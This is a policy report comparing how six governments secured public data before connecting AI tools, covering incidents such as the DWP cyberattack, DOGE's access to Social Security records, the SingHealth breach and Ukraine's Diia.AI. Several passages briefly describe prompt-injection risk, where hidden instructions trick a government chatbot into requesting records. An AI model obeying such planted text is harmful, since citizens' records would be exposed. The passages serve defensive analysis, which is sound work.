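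Ministers listed the widespread adoption of generative AI among the risks too large for any single organisation, which the unit would manage centrally. Twenty days later, on 26 January, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced projects to test how public data could be joined up, including through AI (*Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*, 2026). At the same time, it planned to increase the country's AI computing capacity sixfold. Testing first is sensible, provided that someone decides beforehand what security evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

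The same department owned the cyber plan, and its most senior official was personally responsible for the risk across government. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported that Burnham, the new prime minister, disbanded the department in July, and that peers in the House of Lords questioned ministers about the consequences for AI and science. The plan had lost its original owner after about six months, though the cyber unit's coordination centre was still working in November.

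In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government doesn't centrally track its use of AI models. The cyber unit therefore can't measure the size of the risk it manages. If an attack method, such as a new form of prompt injection, worked against one model, the unit would have to ask each department whether it was exposed.

Britain does well on the first two of the four tests from the first section. It has a written baseline, the Cyber Assessment Framework, and outside assessors who check critical systems against it. The assessors reported bad results, which suggests they were not lenient.

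The framework has much less power over launches. The head of each organisation decides how much cyber risk to accept, within limits set by central government, and is also responsible for delivering its services. An assessment that finds gaps leads to an improvement plan, and nothing in the published scheme automatically suspends the system or blocks a new AI connection to it. No British department has announced that a security finding stopped or delayed an AI project. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the benefits department had abandoned several AI prototypes, but officials gave reasons such as reliability and difficulty in expanding them. Britain comes closest to the parallel order, although the plan's references to pilots and scaling suggest the staged one.

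### A national library that holds no private records

The National Data Library became much less risky than its name suggests. The government rebuilt data.gov.uk, its existing website for open data (data that anyone may use), instead of bringing tax, health and benefit records together in a central store. The library's team links to data that public bodies have already published "rather than holding it centrally" (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026, *The National Data Library*). Its first priority was removing dead links. It has removed 60,818 of them, cutting their share of all links from more than 30 percent to about 7 percent.

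A minister told an MP in October that the site lists more than 46,000 datasets and that most need no permission to use, according to UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). The National Data Library launched in June 2026, according to Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, published that month. The UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) gives the launch date as June 2025, probably by mistake, since the group that advised on the design began work only in September 2025.

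An attacker who broke into this library would find mostly data that is already public. The main danger is that someone could combine published tables, as the American census experiment showed. Ministers have not said that they chose the smaller design because of a security finding, so the choice can't count as a case of a security check changing a project. It also doesn't settle what they will do about the private records that companies and researchers most want.

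### The attack on the benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and it spends more than any other British department. It was attacked in late November 2026, and the public record runs as follows:

- **Thursday 26 November.** The department noticed "unusual activity" and took its public portal offline, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Claimants lost online access to pensions, disability benefits and Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.
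- **Friday 27 November.** Officials announced a "cyber incident" in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) and said that regular payments would continue. They restored the internal systems so that staff could work.
- **Saturday 28 November.** The department confirmed that the attack was deliberate, as ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported.
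- **Wednesday 2 December.** Universal Credit came back online after six days. The online services for pensions and for personal independence payments, which help disabled people with extra costs, were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.
- **Thursday 3 December.** Officials warned claimants that access to Universal Credit might come and go at first, according to Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*. A minister told an MP that the department had not estimated the cost, an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

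Claimants had problems even though payments continued, because someone who loses a job needs to make a new claim and someone already on Universal Credit has to report changes in income or rent. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* explains how to have a new claim backdated and how to avoid a sanction, which is a cut in benefit for missing a requirement. It also warns about scams, which fraudsters can attempt without stolen records because millions of claimants have heard about the attack.

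The department said there was "no evidence of customer data loss", although some of the affected systems held personal data (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). This is encouraging, but the department said it within days of the attack, and the French tax authority took seven weeks to learn of its June theft. British investigators have not said how the attackers got in, how far they went or how long they had been there before Thursday, so the quick shutdown may or may not mean that the attack was detected quickly.

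Ministers were more definite about the use of AI. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said that the government was "confirming" it. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that AI tools had enabled the attack. Downing Street's statement that day said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI had been used.

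Burnham also told MPs that "we're at the tipping point" and cited a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people can control it, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The government has not published evidence for any of this. Martin notes that it did not say which agency had made the assessment, or whether people had used AI to help with the attack or an AI agent had carried it out. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because hackers used ordinary scripts to run thousands of commands long before language models existed. The claim is still plausible, because the National Cyber Security Centre had recently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

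The department uses AI on claimants' information, but nothing published links that use to the attack. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department had a model read claimants' letters, about 25,000 a day, to find people in urgent need. Like the imaginary benefits assistant, such a tool reads text written by strangers. If it only sorts letters for staff and can't send anything out, a hidden instruction could move a letter up or down the queue but couldn't be used to steal anyone's records.

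The department also tried Microsoft 365 Copilot with about 3,500 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in May 2025, was present for at least the last part of that trial, though nobody is known to have used it against the department. A check by the department before launch would very probably have missed it, so the useful protection was to limit which files those staff, and therefore Copilot, could open.

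In October an MP asked what discussions the department had held with the government's digital service, the cyber unit and the National Cyber Security Centre about buying AI. The minister replied on 2 November that suppliers must provide security evidence, that officials assess it against government requirements, and that these checks continue throughout the contract (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). She did not say whether the department had spoken to any of the three bodies.

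After the attack, Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Ministers could have used such a review in January 2025 to decide which departments were ready for AI. They have not said whether departments that do badly in the new review will have to pause their AI projects.

### American agencies receive orders to share

The United States started by opening its data systems to new people. On taking office on 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary body that Elon Musk led in practice. He ordered agencies to give its staff prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. The order required DOGE to follow "rigorous data protection standards" but did not specify them.

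On 20 March Trump signed a second order, against information "silos", meaning data that one agency keeps from another. It gave officials chosen by the president or by agency heads access to all unclassified data for finding waste, fraud and abuse. It also required agencies to share and consolidate records, and to withdraw within 30 days any internal guidance that prevented this. The order called for the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal funding.

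The administration had serious reasons for wanting agencies to share data. People can make claims to one programme that another agency's records would disprove, and the government keeps paying some people who have died. Federal auditors had long asked for better sharing. Before Trump returned to office, Congress had let a Treasury office that screens payments use Social Security's full list of deaths for a trial period. That arrangement gave one office one kind of record for one purpose, while the order on silos had no comparable limits. The order applied "consistent with law", so existing security rules stayed in force, but it added no security test.

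The table gives the main steps of 2025 and the security approval that each one had.

| Month | Step | Security approval | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) opened federal employees' files to DOGE staff | A judge found that the agency had departed from its required security standards | The judge ruled in October 2026 that the access was unlawful |
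| February | The Treasury let a DOGE engineer into its payment systems | A plan by Treasury staff, with read-only access and an agency laptop | Staff mistakenly let him change records; a judge suspended DOGE's access |
| March | Social Security continued giving DOGE staff access to its records | From 20 March, a judge required training, background checks and, usually, anonymised data | The Supreme Court suspended those conditions in June |
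| May | Homeland Security connected its citizenship-checking service to Social Security numbers | None published; the notice required by the Privacy Act came at the end of October | States used the service to check millions of registered voters |
| June and July | DOGE staff copied the main Social Security database to a separate cloud account, according to a whistleblower | The chief information officer gave provisional approval and accepted the risk | Congress and the courts asked questions; no confirmed theft by an outsider |
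| August and September | Agencies gave their staff commercial chat assistants | Agencies approved particular products and restricted the data staff could enter | Wider use across government |

In the Treasury case, the plan failed but the court's check on access worked. A later examination found that the engineer, who had by then resigned, had emailed a spreadsheet of people's names and payments to officials at another agency without encryption or approval. In February Judge Jeannette Vargas stopped DOGE staff from using the payment systems, partly because the Treasury had rushed the arrangement without properly addressing the security risks. In April she agreed to give one named person access once he had completed the training that other Treasury staff take. This is the clearest example in either country of a security finding that delayed access and then changed its terms.

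### The copied Social Security database

Charles Borges was the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and issues the numbers that Americans use as proof of identity. In August 2025 he alleged in a formal whistleblower disclosure that DOGE staff had placed a live copy of Numident, the database of everyone who has ever applied for a Social Security number, in a cloud account without independent security controls. Numident holds names, birth dates, citizenship and parents' names, and covers more than 300 million living Americans. Borges said nobody outside the project was tracking who used the copy. He resigned days later and said the agency had forced him out.

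The agency's security staff had rated the project high risk and warned that unauthorised access to Numident could be catastrophic. The chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who had come from DOGE, approved the project in July. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and that he accepted all the risks.

The American authorisation rule allows this, because a senior official decides after the assessment whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment worked, because staff identified and recorded the danger, but like the OPM auditors in 2014, they had no power to refuse.

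The agency denied that the data was in danger. It said that it knew of no compromise and that the copy was in a long-used environment "walled off from the internet". The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, gave Congress a similar assurance. Borges had not claimed that an outsider had stolen the data, so his account and the agency's may both be accurate. Even if hackers would struggle to reach a copy, it may be impossible to tell what an authorised user did with it. Ross Anderson thought British officials neglected this danger with medical records.

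In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court in Maryland. It said DOGE staff at Social Security had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved for its records. The agency could not determine what data they had put there or whether it still existed. One of the DOGE staff had also signed a "voter data agreement" with a political group that hoped to overturn election results, but the agency had found no evidence that the group received any data.

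These admissions support Borges's general concern about missing oversight, but they relate to events in March 2025, before the copying he described. The judge in Maryland opened an inquiry into whether DOGE had ignored her orders to stop using the data. She refused the government's request to drop the inquiry, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

A third question is whether a DOGE employee took a database of every Social Security number. American Oversight, a group that uses public records laws to investigate the government, sued the agency for related documents in November 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026). No court has found that a theft took place.

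### What the courts decided

In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Social Security to give the DOGE team access so that its members could "do their work". The Court was deciding whether to suspend the Maryland judge's conditions while the case continued, and it did not rule that the access was secure. The administration had argued that the conditions kept DOGE from finding fraud and modernising old systems. Three justices dissented.

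Unions sued the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) over DOGE's access to its records. In June 2025 Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had probably broken the law, and wrote that it had departed from "cybersecurity standards that they are obligated to follow". On 20 October 2026 she made a final ruling that OPM had violated the Privacy Act by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped to bring the case. *Judge* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that she wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the access.

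Cote will decide the remedy later. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want any copies that DOGE staff still hold to be deleted. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that the government argues no further relief is needed. A judge can order an agency to close an account, but she can enforce the deletion of copies only if someone knows where they are, and the Cloudflare episode shows that an agency may not know.

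Another case may add to the government's costs. A judge in Washington has let federal employees proceed with a proposed class action over the sharing of their data, and has refused to reconsider that decision, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

None of these rulings is about AI, but the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff had put Education Department records into AI software to look for spending cuts, and that the records included personal information about people who manage grants. The department has not published a security approval for that use. DOGE seems to have gained access to the department's data first and then used AI on it, and the lawsuits followed.

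### The federal AI rules

The US government's official AI programme has been more careful than DOGE. On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to adopt AI faster and set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit. Before launch, an agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements.

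On paper, a failed check can stop an AI system, which the British framework doesn't provide for. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would seriously obstruct important work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office, but the decision stays inside the agency, as did the decision to accept the risk of copying Numident. Most of the practices concern accuracy and fairness, and security still depends on the older authorisation rule and on FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services for the whole federal government. A separate procurement memo bars AI suppliers from training their public models on an agency's private data without its consent.

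American agencies also publish annual lists of their AI uses, and the 2024 lists contained more than 1,700. Auditors can use these lists to choose which systems to inspect, although listing a system doesn't make it safer. Britain's central government couldn't make that choice from its own records.

The health department's introduction of ChatGPT in September 2025 shows how the programme can work. Officials authorised ChatGPT for data of moderate sensitivity and told all staff they could use it for most internal work, but prohibited them from entering some kinds of information, including patients' protected health records. ChatGPT was not connected to the department's databases, so a mistake could expose only what an employee typed or uploaded. This was a sensible first stage, although the prohibition depended on tens of thousands of people obeying it.

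The next step is harder because many of the services that agencies must now integrate with America.gov depend on personal records of the kind the health department kept out of ChatGPT. Agencies have not yet published the security evidence they would require before connecting these services.

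## Did Singapore, South Korea, Ukraine and Estonia secure their data before adding AI?

Singapore, South Korea, Ukraine and Estonia look like better examples of securing data before adding AI than Britain and the United States, which expanded AI while much of their older technology still needed repair. Singapore and Ukraine each suffered a serious attack before launching a government AI assistant, which gave them a reason to repair their systems first. South Korea kept its civil servants' work computers off the internet for 19 years, and Estonia never put its registers in one place.

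### Singapore: a review that began before chatbots

SingHealth is Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. An attacker got into its network in August 2017, probably by tricking staff with fake emails, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, the attacker copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients and the medicine records of 160,000, Lim (2019) reported in *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated*. The attacker specifically targeted the prime minister's records.

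A committee of inquiry found that the attacker was skilled, probably a state-linked group, but that its success was "not inevitable". MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a statement to parliament, summarises the findings. Engineers could have fixed many of the technical weaknesses beforehand, and some staff in charge of incident response failed to act on clear signs of an attack. SingHealth depended entirely on its technology supplier, IHiS, and could not judge the risks itself. The data protection regulator fined the two organisations a total of S$1 million.

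Singapore had cut most civil servants' work computers off from the internet in 2016, but the hospitals had not done the same. Days after the theft became public, Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said that they could and should have.

The government then paused the launch of all its new systems from 20 July to 3 August 2018, while officials checked whether the attacker had entered other systems and added monitoring to critical databases. Few other governments have done this, but the pause lasted only two weeks and came more than four years before ChatGPT appeared.

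Other leaks followed. Someone published a register of people with HIV, probably from a copy that a doctor had put on a memory stick, and a supplier left a blood donor database on an open server. In March 2019 the prime minister ordered a review. Inspectors for the Public Sector Data Security Review Committee examined 336 of the government's 2,840 systems, in 94 agencies. About three quarters of the agencies had broken at least one of the government's data rules, which had been in place for 18 years, and the inspectors rated 13 percent of agencies high-risk. Common faults included failing to review administrators' account activity and mishandling live data copied into test systems.

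The remedies the committee proposed in 2019 would also apply to an AI tool that reads records through an account. The committee wanted limits on how much data one account could read and for how long, so that a thief with an officer's laptop and password could not copy a whole database. It also wanted staff to fetch single records instead of downloading everything, and software to close accounts automatically when people changed jobs.

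The Public Sector Data Security Review Committee (2019) set a deadline of the end of 2021 for 80 percent of systems. The other 20 percent, which needed substantial rebuilding, had until the end of 2023. The government set aside S$1 billion over three years for this and other cybersecurity work, according to MDDI's *Review of public sector data security practices*.

The government turned the review into 24 initiatives. The table compares their progress with the history of Pair, a chatbot for civil servants. Information on the initiatives comes from Smart Nation Singapore's *Update on the Government's Personal Data Protection Efforts* (2023) and MDDI's *Fifth Update on the Government's Personal Data Protection Efforts* (2024). Pair's dates come from Open Government Products, the state software team that built it.

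| Period | Security work | AI for civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Government accepts the review in full | No language models in use |
| January to March 2023 | 22 of the 24 initiatives complete | Pair in development |
| April to June 2023 | Rules on what staff may type into language models | Pair trial in 7 agencies, then with 5,000 officers |
| July to September 2023 | Two initiatives outstanding | Pair open to all public officers |
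| January to March 2024 | All 24 complete by 31 March | 11 agencies get a version that works by email |
| April to June 2024 | Work continues under the same rules | SingHealth and schools join Pair |

Singapore opened Pair to everyone at least six months before it finished its last two security initiatives, which covered limits on access and protection of stored data. In April 2023, as the trials began, the software that closes old accounts covered only 63 percent of eligible systems.

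That mattered less than it might have, because Pair couldn't query the systems that were still waiting. Officers typed text into it and, later, uploaded files. The government also limited which data could go to which kind of model, in rules that MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on Regulations on Input Prompts* (2024) sets out:

- Highly sensitive data and applications stay off the internet.
- For sensitive data, agencies may adapt an openly available model, but must run it on government machines.
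- For less sensitive data, agencies may use a commercial model under a contract that stops the supplier from keeping the data and limits its use in training.

Pair is cleared for documents up to "Restricted" on the government's secrecy scale and "Sensitive Normal" on a second scale, which measures how much disclosure would harm a person or business (Open Government Products, *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI*, 2024). The review gave a history of infectious disease as an example of data that may be highly sensitive, so a file like the HIV register should not go into Pair. GovTech, the government's technology agency, says outside chatbots such as ChatGPT may receive only public data. MDDI (2026) told parliament in July that this approach still applies.

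Singapore secured its data and added AI in stages, based on how sensitive the data was. This approach depends partly on officers labelling their documents correctly. The National Heart Centre has used Pair to analyse large amounts of clinical text, which is safe if the patients' identities have been thoroughly removed. A government tool for removing identities had anonymised 20 million documents by March 2024.

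Singapore began experimenting with AI agents before its tool for keeping track of them was ready. In August 2025 a minister said agencies were already trying agents on business licence applications and paperwork for social aid. A registry recording who owns each agent and what it does was still in development in June 2026, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). GovTech was also testing limits on what agents may do, such as a ban on deleting files or emailing outsiders.

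GovTech is also using AI to improve security. It has used automated tools to attack its own systems since January 2026, and wants to extend this to about 2,000 systems that hold citizens' data. GovTech's chief executive said that an agency testing once a year is "only secure once a year". Human testers can take a couple of months to complete each test.

### Did Singapore's incidents fall?

The government publishes counts of its own data incidents. The years below run to the end of March.

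| Year ending | Low severity | Medium | High or worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | 37 | 5 | 75 |
| 2021 | 64 | 44 | 0 | 108 |
| 2022 | 126 | 52 | 0 | 178 |
| 2023 | 136 | 46 | 0 | 182 |
| 2024 | 172 | 29 | 0 | 201 |

The total nearly tripled, but officials attribute the latest rise to more digital services and perhaps better reporting. The fall in medium incidents and the absence of serious ones are more encouraging. However, the government grades its own incidents, and five serious cases in one year are too few to show a trend. The SingHealth theft happened before the period the table covers.

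The ministry's list of annual updates ends with the 2024 edition, and several incidents have happened since. On 9 December 2024 the companies regulator launched a new website whose search page showed people's full national identity numbers to anyone. It removed the function on 13 December, after public complaints. The official review, the Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *Report of the Review into the Public Disclosure of Full NRIC Numbers* (2025), found security lapses at the regulator that broke the government's data rules, Singapore Law Watch reported. The disclosure came nine months after the last of the 24 initiatives, on a new system rather than a legacy one.

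In July 2026 someone gained access to a data set that IBM, a supplier to the Singapore Land Authority, held for development and testing. It contained the names, identity numbers and past property addresses of about 70,000 people, according to CNA's *Data of 70,000 people compromised in cybersecurity incident involving SLA's vendor IBM* (2026). The inspectors had found the same weakness, real data in test systems, seven years earlier.

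On 12 November 2026 the Agency for Integrated Care, which coordinates services for the elderly, said an attacker might have seen the details of up to 4,064 health and care workers (AsiaOne, *AIC hit by cybersecurity incident*, 2026). The 2019 inspection had not covered the agency because it is a company under a health ministry holding company. A baseline for "all government systems" can miss companies like this that do public work. The breach came during a month of breaches at Singaporean organisations. Tham (2026) called the month unprecedented in *Why data breaches are surging in Singapore*, though the national cyber agency considered the breaches opportunistic rather than part of a coordinated campaign.

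None of these incidents is reported to have involved an AI tool reading government records, and none affected nearly as many people as the SingHealth breach, which affected 1.5 million. The evidence suggests only that Singapore's data losses from government systems have been smaller since the review, and that officials kept the most sensitive data away from commercial models.

### South Korea: 19 years behind a wall

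South Korea's National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, also sets security rules for government networks. Under its network separation policy, agencies kept the network officials used for sensitive work apart from the internet. Financial regulators imposed a similar rule on banks after a 2013 attack disrupted three of them, according to Access Partnership (2024), a consultancy.

When work files are kept on a separate network from the internet, an intruder who takes over a computer that browses the web can't reach them, because no cable or software connects the two networks. But the best-known language models run in their makers' data centres, and users reach them over the internet. An official could ask a chatbot general questions from the internet side, but couldn't give it documents from the work side. The same rule applied to press releases and intelligence reports, so officials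 couldn't use AI on either.

South Korea in effect followed a version of the strict order, in which security comes before deployment, although it adopted the policy long before officials had to consider language models. By default, the policy kept a barrier around the work network, and services that needed to connect across it could not launch there.

The replacement is the National Network Security Framework, or N2SF. It sorts data into three grades (confidential, sensitive and open), according to Son, a reporter for the news site Digital Today. Each grade has its own controls, so officials can use generative AI and outside cloud services for less sensitive work. Open data could make up more than 80 percent of the total at agencies that serve the public, according to an estimate in Digital Today. That figure comes from an article about a security supplier that stands to sell more software,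 but if it is roughly right, the old policy kept AI away from a lot of harmless data.

In October 2025, South Korea's intelligence service confirmed that hackers had been reading documents in Onnara, the system ministries use to draft and approve paperwork, from September 2022 until July 2025. They had stolen officials' digital certificates and passwords and used them to log in through the remote-access service for staff working from home. The intelligence service said the faults behind the breach included weak identity checks in the remote-access service, and the government added a telephone check.

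The separation policy had one official exception, for remote work. For almost three years, the hackers used the remote-access service, which was built to let people through the barrier. The intrusion did not involve AI access to the records, but it shows that strictly limiting which networks may connect does not remove the need to check who is logging in. An AI connection would have been another authorised way through the barrier.

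The second test was a fire on 26 September 2025, when a battery ignited at a national data centre in Daejeon. More than 700 government systems went offline, and restoring all of them took about three months. The fire also destroyed the only copy of about 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, stored on a shared drive that officials said was too large to back up. Indonesia's ministries had also gone without backups in a data centre that ransomware disabled a year earlier. The separation policy was designed to prevent leaks, so an agency could comply with it fully and still lose all its data in a fire.

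Three days after the fire, the security supplier Fasoo announced that it would join a trial of N2SF on the shared AI platform the government is building for its ministries, Asia Business Daily reported. The trial was meant to produce a model for securing AI across the public sector. Starting with a trial was sensible because faults in the new controls could appear before many agencies relied on them.

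In May 2026 the framework entered the national cybersecurity guidelines. According to Digital Today, the guidelines also call for agencies to spend at least 15 percent of their technology budgets on security, make security specialists at least 10 percent of their technology staff, and require more than a password from remote workers and system administrators. The login requirement addresses the weakness behind the Onnara intrusion.

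South Korea has therefore moved from a strict order to a staged one. It is still unclear whether the staged order works, because the framework isn't mandatory and Son reports that the government is offering incentives to institutions that have held back. An agency that hasn't graded its data can't soundly decide what an AI tool may read. Reports of data leaks from public bodies more than doubled in 2024, under the old system, but Asia Business Daily's *Half of Last Year's Personal Data Breaches Were Due to Hacking* attributes the rise partly to stricter reporting rules.

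### Ukraine: an assistant eight months after the attack

On 19 December 2024 hackers took down the state registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages about 60 databases. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian military intelligence. The registers record births, marriages, wills, companies and property ownership. Most sales of homes and land stopped because nobody could transfer property without the register, according to *Ukraine* (2025), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

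Ukraine had a data exchange layer, Trembita, built on the same Estonian ideas as X-Road. It didn't help here, because the registers it connected were kept together under one ministry and all failed at once. 112.ua reported that the tax service, the pension fund, the border guard and other bodies lost their links to the registers. Diia, the website and phone app Ukrainians use for public services, lost its link too.

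The ministry restored the registers in order of urgency, starting with those notaries use. Online registration of births and marriages returned on 4 January and the company register on 9 January, according to Ukrinform's *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*. On 20 January, a month after the attack, the ministry announced that all the registers were working (Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025)). A pro-Russian group had claimed that it copied the data and deleted the backups, but the recovery shows that usable copies survived. The minister said that no data had been lost, but gave only a weaker assurance about leaks, saying early on that nobody had confirmed one.

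The ministry said it had strengthened security as the first registers came back online, but didn't describe the changes. It also backed a bill to create a network of cybersecurity specialists in every state body that handles important data, part of what the minister called a "Pentagon for state registers", according to Ukrainian News.

On 1 September 2025, a little over seven months after the last register was restored, a different ministry, the Ministry of Digital Transformation, launched Diia.AI. It presented the system as the world's first state-run AI agent that provides services as well as answers. Estonia, Singapore and Britain already had government assistants, as GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* notes, but a Ukrainian could ask Diia.AI for an income certificate and receive an official one.

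Diia.AI has deeper access to state records than Pair does. Once a user logs in, it can fetch her income certificate and check what property or businesses the registers list under her name. East Europe Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, says it "accesses registries independently". Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model in Google's cloud, according to Glavnoe's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025). *Diia.AI on mobile*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, says that personal data doesn't enter the public version of Gemini and never leaves Diia's protected systems. Both statements can be true if those systems include a private section of Google's cloud, or if the model only identifies the request and Diia's own software fetches the certificate. The second arrangement would be considerably safer, but the ministry hasn't said which it uses.

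Diia.AI's design is reassuring in that the assistant fetches the records of the person typing, so a user who fools it gains only what she could already see. The imaginary benefits assistant failed because its account could read every claimant's records. Diia.AI is safe from that theft if the registers themselves, and not just the model's instructions, block requests for anyone else's records.

The government widened the service gradually, starting with income certificates. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reported that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and received over 6,000 certificates. That suggests most users only asked questions. The assistant later reached the phone app with three new services, including paying traffic fines and getting proof of residence, but the ministry still called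 it a test version.

Ukraine followed the staged order in what it allowed the assistant to do. The parallel order better describes how it handled the systems behind the assistant, because the government launched the assistant while still planning long-term protection for the registers, and no ministry published a security check that it had to pass. Nobody has reported a theft through the assistant, but that is limited evidence for the method, because users had ordered only 6,000 certificates after six months, too few to put much strain on the connection.

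### Estonia: no central store to connect

An Estonian agency that wants an AI service to use another agency's records must go through the X-Road data exchange like any other member, so the model can only make the fixed requests that a register accepts. Estonian agencies began putting a shared chatbot, Bürokratt, on their websites in 2022, and its designers planned for logged-in users to reach services through X-Road.

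X-Road identifies the organisation that sends a request, but leaves that organisation to check which employee is asking and why. A register that receives a valid request from, say, the town that wanted to trace a pet's owner therefore can't reliably tell whether a clerk or a language model wrote it. If a hidden instruction tricks the town's chatbot, X-Road will deliver any data the town has permission to request. Those permissions limit how much data a manipulated chatbot can get, but each organisation is responsible for preventing the manipulation.

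The exchange does give Estonians a check that people in most countries lack. They can log in to a tracker that shows which organisations have looked at their data in participating registers, and complain if they see no reason for the access.

In July 2021 a thief in Estonia showed that fixed requests don't prevent bulk extraction. A state service released a person's identity photograph in response to requests with the right details and a digital certificate. The thief already had people's names and identity codes, which Estonians don't treat as secret, and he forged the certificates, which the service did not check properly. He sent requests one at a time from thousands of internet addresses and collected 286,438 photographs, about one for every five residents. He never got into the database itself, according to the Information System Authority's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the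 Information System Authority stopped*.

Each request looked like an ordinary one from a citizen for a photograph. A download limit per user, which would have helped in France, would not have caught the attacker, because he appeared to be thousands of users. The sign of the attack was the total number of queries, and SK ID Solutions, the company that issues Estonia's digital certificates, warned the authority on 16 July that it was rising. On 21 July the authority detected the mass download through extra monitoring and closed the service, according to The Baltic Times' *Hundreds of thousands of ID photos illegally downloaded in Estonia* (2021). The police arrested a suspect in Tallinn that week. Five days was slow after a warning, but much faster than the ten months at SingHealth or the three years in South Korea.

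The damage was also narrower. The thief got photographs but nothing from the tax or health registers, which are stored elsewhere under separate agreements. Existing identity documents stayed valid, and nobody could log in to public services with a photograph. If the photographs had been stored centrally with everything else, the same flaw might have exposed much more, depending on how the service that gave access to the store was built.

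On 9 July 2021, Estonia's Information System Authority had closed part of the state portal where logged-in company representatives could see the names, identity codes and workplaces of 336,733 people (Information System Authority, *Data on more than 300,000 people were available on the state portal*, 2021). Both faults were in services run by the authority, which also manages the data exchange. Keeping registers separate doesn't prevent this kind of exposure when a service connected to them shows users too much.

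Estonia has at least once accepted serious disruption to deal with a security flaw. In 2017 foreign researchers found that a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 identity cards might let an attacker work out a card's secret key. The cards were the main way to access the country's digital services. That November the government suspended their certificates until owners updated them, although nobody had shown that anyone had exploited the flaw.

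Of the four countries, Estonia comes closest to securing access between registers before adding AI, because an AI service is subject to the same security baseline that has applied to every new member since 2001. Auditors' doubts about how carefully private members are checked still apply. Estonia has also not yet tried the hardest part, letting a model run free-form queries across many registers, so its record gives more support for refusing that kind of access than guidance on granting it safely.

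### Size, money, authority and luck

Estonia has about 1.4 million people and Singapore about six million. Singapore could send inspectors to 94 agencies in seven months, which would be a much bigger job in a country with thousands of local authorities. A small state can also have one team monitor one data exchange. But being small doesn't reduce the harm when something fails. One faulty Estonian service exposed the data of a fifth of the population.

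Money probably helped Singapore, but South Korea is also rich and has plenty of engineers, and it still left remote access weakly protected for years and a vital drive without a backup. Ukraine, much poorer and at war, restored its registers in a month, while South Korea took about three months to restore its systems after the fire. A fire destroys machines as well as data, so the comparison shows only that spending doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

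Central authority explains more of Singapore's results. GovTech has 3,900 employees, places about 1,600 engineers inside other agencies, and provides shared tools that small agencies could not build themselves. In 2018, one office could pause every new system. Auditors at the American personnel office could only recommend closing systems, and British departments decide for themselves how much risk to accept. A federal country could copy Singapore's measures and still have no one with the power to impose them. Strong authority also spreads mistakes, as when South Korea's intelligence service applied one rule to all data for 19 years.

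Singapore's timing was also lucky. The government committed the S$1 billion in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, because hackers had stolen patients' data. No minister had to delay a popular AI launch to get the work funded. Singapore is therefore good evidence that earlier repairs make a later AI launch safer, but almost no evidence that a government can use the promise of AI to get repairs funded.

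Something may also have gone wrong with Diia.AI without anyone noticing. Intruders read South Korea's document system for almost three years before they were detected, and Diia.AI has been running for only fifteen months.

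## When is waiting worth its cost?

Singapore paid for most of its repairs before there was demand for a government chatbot. Most other governments still have repairs to make, so they have to choose between launching now and waiting. Official figures give a rough estimate of part of the cost of waiting.

### What delay costs

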